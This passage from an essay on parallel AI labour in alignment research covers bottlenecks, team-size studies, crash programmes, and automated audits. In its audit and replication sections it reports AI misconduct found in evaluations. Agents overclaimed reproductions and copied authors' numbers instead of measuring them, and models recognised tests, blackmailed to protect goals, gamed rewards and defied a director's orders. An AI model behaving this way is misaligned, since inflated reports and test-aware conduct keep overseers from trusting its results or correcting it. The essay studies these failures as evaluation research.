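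The other restriction is the set of tasks the AI can do at all. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly separates efficiency, the work an AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. During a hold, efficiency can keep rising while capability stays roughly fixed. If people had to do 5 of the 20 weeks of serial thinking in the invented project, a hundred copies at five times human speed would need 18.1 weeks instead of 14.1, even if the people were never late.

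Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model unrestricted AI progress in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that bottleneck tasks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. While a hold freezes capability, no new model arrives to take over the remaining tasks, though better tools might let the existing model do a few more of them.

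### Many attempts at the same problem

Copies can also work on the same problem separately, and somebody then keeps the best answer. This takes as long as a single attempt no matter how many copies take part, so adding copies improves the answer without saving time.

If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 100 independent attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. The first 100 attempts therefore provide most of the gain, and the other 9,900 add less than 1.4 standard deviations. Similarly, if men's heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the tallest of 100 men will on average be about 18 centimetres above the mean, and the tallest of 10,000 about 27.

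The gains are much larger if a few ideas are far better than the rest. Suppose quality follows a heavy-tailed distribution in which the lowest value is 1 and the chance of exceeding any higher value x is 1/x². The average quality is 2, but the expected best is about 18 for 100 attempts and 177 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many attempts make the best one about ten times better. Nobody knows which distribution describes ideas in alignment. If one rare insight could change the whole field, a heavy-tailed distribution may be more accurate.

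Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to share their biases. If the quality of attempts is normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain falls by half. The best of 10,000 such attempts is then only about as good as the best of 23 independent ones. Training copies to think differently could therefore help more than running many more of them. Experiments on teams of AI researchers have begun to measure how strongly their ideas converge.

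Someone also has to identify the best attempt. If a grader's scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, again assuming normal distributions, choosing the top-scoring attempt gives only half the gain. Graders who consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer can do worse, because a larger pool contains more persuasive examples of it.

Working in rounds can achieve much more than making all the attempts at once. Suppose 1,000 copies attempt a problem in each of ten rounds, with each new round starting from the best result of the last. If each round gains 3.2 standard deviations and the gains add up, the total is 32 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for 10,000 simultaneous attempts. Both approaches use the same number of attempts, but the rounds take ten times as long. Real gains would probably shrink from round to round. Even so, when a workforce can build on its own results, additional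 copies cannot fully replace calendar time.

### Experimental compute as a limit

AI researchers and the experiments they design both run on chips, so how much extra copies help depends on whether research is shorter of labour or of computing power for experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for a fixed amount of compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops extra labour from speeding up progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, so in their model extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

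Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Effective research effort grows 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. They looked at how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from researchers to chips between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their main estimate is 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

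A second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since results from small experiments may not hold in large ones. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, which cannot be the true value but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

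The data are not enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell to 0.89, just below the value at which compute becomes a hard limit.

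In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged the evidence on this question mixed, mainly because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small training runs, but some improvements are hard to see at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces a language model's memory use. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its benefits were not obvious. It later became important in much larger models.

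Better data would have to come from AI companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. The disclosures that Larsen and Dean want for pacing AI would provide some of this data.

A capability hold would probably ease the compute limit over time. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, large experiments need more and more compute because companies keep building larger models. More efficient training does not help, because companies use the compute it saves to train even larger models. If the capability of the largest models stayed fixed, this growth would stop, and every gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for an experiment at that level. This would help only if the rules let companies use their chips for such experiments.

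Alignment tasks also differ in how much compute they need. Each attempt by Chen and colleagues' agents needed only one processor, and theory needs almost no experimental compute. Testing whether a method works on the most capable models needs far more, and the limit on large experiments matters most for these tests.

Where experiments matter, a company must divide its chips between running experiments and running more copies. If labour and compute count equally and σ is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, an equal split gives the most research. A company that used 90 percent of its chips for copies would get 60 percent of the research input it would get from an equal split. If it could coordinate well enough to keep only some of those copies busy, it should give experiments an even larger share.

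## What the history of human research shows about adding researchers

Estimating how much extra researchers add requires evidence beyond speedup formulas. The only long record of growing research workforces comes from human science, where teams have grown, fields publish far more papers, and some industries employ many times more researchers than they did fifty years ago.

### Larger teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to find out whether each one replaced or extended the work it built on. For each paper, their disruption index sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (n₁), those that cite both (n₂), and those that cite only the references (n₃).

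D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The index runs from −1 for purely developmental work to 1 for purely disruptive work. A 1987 paper with a simple model of collapsing sandpiles scores 0.86, because later researchers mostly cited it without the earlier work it built on. A 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, scores −0.58, because later researchers usually cited the older work too. Both papers were important, and the second contributed to a Nobel Prize.

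Papers became less disruptive with each added author. Among single-author papers, 8.6 percent were in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Ten-author papers were more likely to be highly cited, but they tended to build on recent and popular work. The pattern also held when the same scientist moved between small and large teams, so people's different preferences for team size do not fully explain it. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database did not cover. Much alignment research also appears at conferences or online.

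Critics have focused on the disruption index, D. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. D is then 0.2. If the paper had listed a few more references, and 200 other papers cited only those, D would be 0.1 for the same discovery. Larger teams do list more references, and lists have grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average in the journal *Nature* rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020. After adjusting for this growth in 7.8 million articles, they found that team size made very little difference to D, and that its effect turned positive at eight or more coauthors. They also objected to Wu and colleagues' use of percentiles, because most scores lie close to zero and a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others.

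Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, while small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention. Lin, Li and Wu used the same statistical model but counted citations for ten years or more, and the negative effect reappeared.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) sharpened the dispute. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. This index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identifies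 prize-winning papers much better than the original index.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new index identifies important work but doesn't distinguish disruptive work from developmental work. The Bose–Einstein paper scores 0.61 on the new index, although it extended an experiment published earlier the same year. Of 107 Nobel papers that the original index classes as developmental, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

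This reply supports a weaker claim than the 2019 paper made. Large teams may well produce more strongly developmental papers without producing fewer disruptive ones. The finding that small teams are more disruptive depends on the measure used, so it is a weak basis for deciding how to organize AI copies.

A related dispute concerns a 2023 *Nature* paper that reported a steep fall in average disruption since 1945. According to The Economist, critics led by Vincent Holst found about 970,000 papers with the maximum score, most of them because the database listed no references. In a random sample of such papers, 93 percent did have references. The original team replied that the decline remains in the critics' data. INSEAD, the business school where the team's lead author works, describes the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. The critics' 2024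 preprint was called *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, but the title of the version published in August 2026, as given by their university in Brussels, VUB (2026), says only that such errors can "partially drive" the decline.

### Crowded fields

More researchers might also slow a field down by publishing more than anyone can read. Chu and Evans (2021) made this argument in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They reasoned that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none spreads through the field.

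The citation record fits this account. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000. Highly disruptive papers also make up a smaller share of the total as fields grow, but multiplying Chu and Evans's shares by the number of papers shows that the number of disruptive papers does not fall.

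| Papers published in a year | Share in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers are therefore associated with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, but most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. If we use papers as a proxy for researchers, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. The estimate compares different fields and years, and it has all the problems of the disruption index.

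The most obvious alternative explanation is age. A young field may try many directions, settle on a good one and then grow because of it. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans say they cannot directly rule this out. When they include the calendar year in the analysis, tenfold growth still raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Simulations give mixed results. In *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024), rapid growth alone can produce stagnation, while in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), a literature four times as large has about a quarter more churn in its citations. An economist quoted in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) said that novelty, and even the boundary of a field, are hard to define. The list of leading papers could also be stable because those papers are right.

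Researchers who entered a field when it was small also cite the leading papers more once it becomes large. The field's current size has 16 to 30 times as much effect on their citations as its size when they started. This matters for Soares's generational argument because, if Chu and Evans are right, a crowded field can get stuck even without a generation of researchers who refuse to change their minds.

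### More researchers for the same rate of progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers. In its best-known example, the computer chip, doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity by this measure has fallen by the same factor. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that reached a similar result outside the United States.

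The main criticism, raised in a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. By that measure, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieves far more than before. Percentage growth makes sense for economists because they use growth models to explain it, but alignment research has no comparable output to measure.

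The chip figures, like the growth data used to estimate λ, cannot show how much of the fall comes from duplicated work and how much from harder problems. During a capability hold, better coordination could reduce the duplication but would not make the problems easier.

### Crash programmes

Crash programmes, in which a government suddenly puts a great deal of labour into one problem, are closer to what a hold would attempt. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. When the US Army took it over in 1942, scientists already had the central ideas. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in late 1938, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, and chemists in California had identified plutonium.

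The Manhattan Project's managers did not know which method would produce enough bomb material, so they paid for several at once. Three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium in different ways, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. By 1945 the uranium plants were working in sequence, with partly enriched uranium from one going into the next.

Some of the work on the plutonium bomb had to wait, despite the money available. The first design was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In spring 1944, the laboratory at Los Alamos received its first samples of plutonium made in a reactor, and measurements showed that the plutonium would start to react too early for this design to work. Tiny earlier samples, made with a particle accelerator, had not revealed the problem so clearly. More physicists could not have measured reactor-made plutonium before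 there was a reactor to make it. In July, the laboratory dropped the gun design for plutonium and moved much of its staff to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, so the work did not start from nothing. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

COVID-19 vaccines took even less time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Much of the conceptual work was again already done. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation, and by 2017 researchers working on a related coronavirus knew how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs.

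Companies developed many Covid-19 vaccines side by side, overlapped the stages of their trials, and built up production before they had results. Larger trials also shortened the wait for evidence, since a trial with 44,000 volunteers records enough infections to judge a vaccine sooner than one with 4,000. But adding volunteers could not shorten the three weeks between doses, or the median of two months of safety follow-up that the US regulator wanted after the second dose.

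The search for an HIV vaccine shows that a large research effort can fail when the central idea is missing. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, after billions of dollars of research, no country had licensed one. Researchers ran many trials, but they had no reliable way to make the body produce antibodies against a virus that varies so much.

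Removing known flaws from AI models looks more like the first two programmes, because researchers can specify the goal and test whether they have met it, while defining what an aligned system would be looks more like the search for an HIV vaccine. Three cases are too few to establish how often crash programmes succeed.

### Dividing mathematics among volunteers

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. The resulting Polymath projects are among the best tests of whether conceptual work can be divided. Gowers asked participants to post small, half-formed ideas instead of thinking alone for weeks.

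The first project looked for a simpler proof of a known theorem about many-dimensional noughts and crosses. Roughly, the theorem is that in a grid with enough dimensions, any selection containing a fixed share of the cells must contain a complete line. In about six weeks, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and outlined a proof. The collaboration was quick, but a small core of experienced mathematicians did much of the work.

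Another project, in 2010, took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about infinite sequences of +1 and −1. Participants ran computer searches and reduced the problem to a more structured kind of sequence, then got stuck. Terence Tao, one of the participants, solved it in 2015 by combining that reduction with ideas from a theorem that Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł had proved earlier that year. A comment on Tao's blog had suggested the connection. Additional volunteers in 2010 could not have relied on this theorem, although they might have proved it themselves.

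The project on gaps between prime numbers is the clearest case of individuals and a group doing different parts of the work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group cut the figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard and, independently, Tao then found a different method, which brought the figure to 600, and the group used it to reach 246 in 2014. Both times, the group was good at improving a method that individuals had found, partly because everyone could see whether a change made the number smaller. By 246, the group had made most of the improvement that the new method allowed.

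### From human researchers to AI copies

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to teams or fields. Some projects need a large team because they need an expensive instrument, and they may develop an existing idea whatever the size of the team. Huang and Xie say their study does not estimate the effect of adding an author to a paper, and neither do the studies they criticize. Trammell's proposed experiment, in which groups of different sizes work on the same problem, would be very expensive with human scientists but fairly cheap with AI agents.

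Some of the human limits may also disappear. AI copies can read far more papers than people can. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams avoid risk partly because they need steady funding and success, and a team of copies needs neither unless its owners impose something similar. But the overload that Chu and Evans describe could return at a later stage if a few human supervisors have to choose among the ideas of a million copies.

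The similarity between copies of an AI is the harder problem. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded from the team-size study that funders should support many small, largely disconnected efforts and expect most to fail. An AI company could separate its copies into thousands of such teams in an afternoon, but they would still share the same training.

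## Evaluations, feature labelling, replications and parameter sweeps in practice

Researchers often name four kinds of alignment work that extra labour should speed up: labelling features, running evaluations, replicating published experiments, and sweeping parameters (running one experiment many times with different settings). AI models now do much of this work. In each case, most of the labour goes into a step that can be split almost perfectly into parallel tasks, but someone has to make decisions before and after that step.

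| Task | Decisions beforehand | Work that copies can do at the same time | Decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labelling | What counts as a feature and as a good label | Writing and scoring labels | What the labels reveal about the model |
| Evaluations | Which behaviour to test, and in what situations | Running and grading conversations | Whether the model would act this way in real use |
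| Replications | Which result to repeat, and how close is close enough | Attempting the papers | Why an attempt failed or two attempts disagree |
| Parameter sweeps | Which settings to vary and what to score | Running the trials of one round | Which settings to try next |

### Labelling features

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model then describes each feature based on passages that activate it, and that model or another tests the description on new text.

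Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published this procedure in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and then predict each neuron's activity on every token (a word or part of a word) from its description. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and true activity, and most scored poorly. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of these neurons and found a correlation of only 0.16.

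In 2025 Paulo and colleagues extended the method to millions of features and added yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In one, called fuzzing, the scoring model receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline for labelling features. One model reads up to 30 passages and writes a one-sentence label. Another model then has to distinguish up to 50 passages on which the feature is active from up to 50 random passages and up to 50 harder ones, on which a similar feature is active instead. Two open models of moderate size write labels and test each other's.

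Testing labels for 100,000 features with 150 questions each takes 15 million questions, but the cost is small. Each passage has at most 33 tokens, so the labelling model reads about 1,000 tokens per feature. Testing adds about 15,000 tokens per feature if each question is 100 tokens long, including the description. Labelling and testing together would then use 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost $160 at an assumed price of ten cents per million. Testing would account for more than 90% of that cost.

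In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without collecting passages. They train a language model to describe feature directions in words, then insert the direction of the feature they want to label. The model can also label features that were not in its training data.

The labels are harder to trust than to produce. Xupeng Chen examined the fuzzing scores of 500 random features on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The software had cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the middle token nearly always had a mark, while in inactive passages it almost never did. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, without reading the description, is right 97.9 percent of the time, counting active and inactive passages equally. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8 percent of the time.

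Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in inactive passages were placed at random, the rule would score 88 percent and its lead would no longer be clear. However, another rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, scores 96.9 percent. The language models do not seem to have used the middle-token shortcut, though only 16 items per model could have revealed its use.

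Chen also cut passages at random points, which removes the clue from the middle token. On these passages, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.33 when it read the right descriptions and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. The labels therefore contain information, but the usual scores measure it poorly.

Chen lists other known faults. A description can predict when a feature is active and still miss how it affects the model's output. Features taken from networks with random weights also score well on the standard measures, even though those networks have learned nothing. More labellers would repeat such faults on every label, and somebody had to question the test itself to find them.

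### Automated audits

Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to test in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the documents and tools for the situation, and talks to the target model over many turns. A judge model grades the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

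To test by hand whether models blackmail people to protect their goals, a researcher would have to invent a company, write its emails, run the models, read the transcripts and add up the results. According to Anthropic, Petri automates all of these steps and reduces the hands-on work of testing a hypothesis to minutes. Researchers still choose the hypothesis, design the scenario and revise it after seeing the results.

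The first release of Petri covered 14 models with 111 seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors and had three judges grade every transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used about 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. With enough computing power, all of these sessions could run in parallel and finish in the time the longest one takes.

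Petri looks for unexpected behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a companion tool, *Bloom*, that measures how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool writes scenarios, runs them in parallel and grades them. They tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. The project took a few days, including the design.

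A large number of audits can provide less evidence than it seems to. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits for each training method it compares, made up of 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure. The audits are not independent, because scores for the same kind of failure resemble one another. If those scores had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 audits would give about as precise an estimate of a model's average score as 140 independent audits. No number of additional audits of the same 15 kinds of failure could raise that figure above 150. Testing new kinds of failure would help more, but someone would have to think of them first.

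Judge models agree with people fairly well if researchers choose the judge carefully. Gupta and colleagues graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. During development, the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to fix mistakes by these two models, which probably raised both correlations.

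In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between human and model ratings varied widely. One of them rated 65 transcripts for how openly the target model expressed suspicion that it was being tested. These ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with Claude Opus 5's scores when it graded only this quality, and 0.76 when it graded about forty qualities at once. The correlation was 0.16 for the older GPT-5.4, which also graded all the qualities at once. The sample included only transcripts that at least one judge had already flagged, so the comparison could not reveal cases that all the judges missed.

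Researchers can measure agreement among judge models without human labour, so they can cover far more transcripts than people could grade. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judge models graded 640 transcripts. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 depending on the behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Disagreement helps researchers find unreliable grades, but judges trained on similar data can agree on the same mistake.

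### Models that recognise tests

An audit is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Earlier research cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues found that some models say they suspect they are being tested in 17 to 21 percent of audits. When researchers showed models an audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic, the models picked the real one 95 percent of the time.

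The problem has grown with newer models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

Rewriting seeds to be more realistic reduces signs of suspicion in the audited model, and so does a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. In the tests for Petri 2.0, the two together cut these signs by a median of 47 percent in Claude models. Another study by Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games its score instead of doing the task, this raised how often models picked the audit as the more realistic transcript from 5 to 33 percent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

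Ahlqvist and colleagues had a second copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it. The auditor rewrote the message, and the copy chose the most realistic version. This raised the share of audits judged more realistic than a real conversation from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5. If models could not tell audits from real conversations, the share would be 50 percent.

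### Repeating published experiments

Replication benchmarks differ mainly in how much the agent receives. CORE-Bench gives agents the authors' working code to rerun, which recent models do almost perfectly. PaperBench gives them 20 machine learning papers without the code, which they have to write themselves. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21 percent. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27 percent, compared with 41 percent for human researchers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results, and these scores are too old to show what agents can do in late 2026.

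In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result and decided in advance how close the agent had to come to it.

| What the papers' authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
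| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. People also fail to reproduce papers fairly often. In one long-running effort, researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, though these weren't the papers the agents tried.

More computing power would not have helped much. A run cost about $12 on average, and failed runs used only 29 percent of their allowance. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents also misjudged their own success. One reported 43 reproductions, but the grading model confirmed only 10.

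In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) explain that replications are hard to specify because papers leave out much of what the researchers did. An agent has to guess the missing details and test its guesses. The team made 310 tasks in which an agent has an hour to recreate a hidden figure from a paper. They then trained Faraday, a small model that directs GPT-5.5 to do the programming. On held-out tasks, Faraday scored about 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5 alone. The team built both the system and the test, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the grading model rated it higher.

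Replicating a hundred papers is therefore parallel work, but replicating one paper takes a sequence of guesses and tests. Several agents can still try the same paper at once. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, agents succeeded much more often with five attempts than with one, provided something could pick out the successful attempt. The published number makes it easier to pick out, but an agent can also copy that number. In nine of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, the agent's main fault was reporting a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

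The Hugging Face reproduction challenge in summer 2026 was much larger. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 of the conference's papers in 19 days and produced 6,816 logbooks, about three per paper. Automated judges found at least one confirmed claim in 51 percent of the papers and confirmed 266 papers in full. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and somebody would have to work out which team was right.

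One entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, concerns *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an alignment paper on how models become deceptive when training rewards them for cheating on coding tests. The agent did not train any model. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, and the model solved two. The logbook records an estimate that the agent verified none of the paper's claims. A single weak entry does not show what better agents could do with such papers.

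Alignment evaluations are easier to repeat because they need no training runs. Gupta and colleagues used their tool to repeat an Anthropic test of whether Claude models favour themselves when choosing between options. Using new scenarios modelled on the originals, Gupta and colleagues got the same ranking of four models as Anthropic.

### Parameter sweeps

Trials in a parameter sweep do not depend on each other, so a laboratory can run them all at once. But running them in rounds often achieves more, as it does with repeated attempts at one problem.

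Suppose researchers train a model to be less sycophantic by penalising flattery, with a penalty strength anywhere from 0 to 100. If the penalty is too weak, the model still flatters, and if it is too strong, the model contradicts users who are right. The score has a single peak somewhere in between. If the trials are evenly spaced, the peak must lie between the trials on either side of the best one. Researchers who work in rounds can spread the next ten trials over that smaller range.

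| Method | Trials so far | Width of the range that contains the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials at once | 100 | 2.0 |
| Rounds of 10, after round 1 | 10 | 18.2 |
| Rounds of 10, after round 2 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Rounds of 10, after round 3 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Rounds of 10, after round 10 | 100 | 0.000004 |

Three rounds of ten trials locate the peak more precisely than 100 simultaneous trials. Matching the precision of all ten rounds would take about 50 million simultaneous trials. If each trial takes half an hour, the ten rounds take five hours and the 100 simultaneous trials take half an hour, but the rounds use only a tenth as many processors at a time.

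Real sweeps gain less than this. Two training runs with the same settings give slightly different scores, and once the differences between settings are smaller than that noise, further narrowing is pointless. Researchers should then repeat the best few settings, which they can do in parallel. If the score has several peaks, ten widely spaced trials may miss the highest one, in which case the later rounds will search in the wrong place. A large first round protects against this.

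Ahlqvist and colleagues made a similar comparison when trying to make audits more realistic. They varied how many times the auditor revised a message, up to 16, and how many drafts it wrote in parallel, up to eight. Adding revisions improved realism the most, while adding drafts alone barely helped. But each revision also moved the audits further from what the researchers wanted to test, so they settled on four parallel drafts with two revisions each.

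The researchers also used about the same amount of computing power on longer audits that explored several branches of a conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch was judged more realistic than a real conversation only 18 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the revised audits. But the branching audits were better at finding bad behaviour, so the better method depends on what researchers want to learn.

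AI agents now run such loops. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and checks the model's score on a fixed metric. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers do the same, using safety benchmarks as the metric.

### Choosing, checking and interpreting a measure

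All of this work depends on someone first choosing a good measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and AI agents building benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Anthropic likewise reports that most of the time spent on new Petri seeds goes into thinking of behaviours and situations to test.

Many people can suggest ideas at once, and Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seeds. Improving a seed takes several rounds, because its author has to read the transcripts from one version before writing the next. If a seed needs five one-day rounds, a thousand authors can finish a thousand seeds in five days, but they can't finish a single seed any sooner.

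Gupta and colleagues describe checking whether sample scenarios capture the intended behaviour as the most hands-on part of using their tool. To test the tool, they instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The tool separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion. Judging by the scores alone, the tool could have failed on that trait, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

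Human checks need interpretation too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed ten cases for each AI judge. One judge looked for agents that edit files when the user has only asked a question, and the reviewer agreed with it in seven of the ten cases. The paper attributes the disagreements to the reviewer, who ignored edits that seemed unimportant even though the written definition counted them. More reviewers would have given a better estimate of how often people disagree with the judge, but someone would still have had to decide whether such edits should count.

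A clear score can also leave the main question open. In September 2026 Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets.

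The more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues raise the same difficulty. They made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look worse and GPT-5.5 look better, and the researchers had to read transcripts to find out why. Sonnet more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour was drastic action under pressure. In one, while running a power station's environmental monitoring, it alerted the regulator against a director's orders. In the realistic version nobody gave such an order, so the audit did not test whether GPT-5.5 would defy one.

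## Experiments with teams of automated alignment researchers

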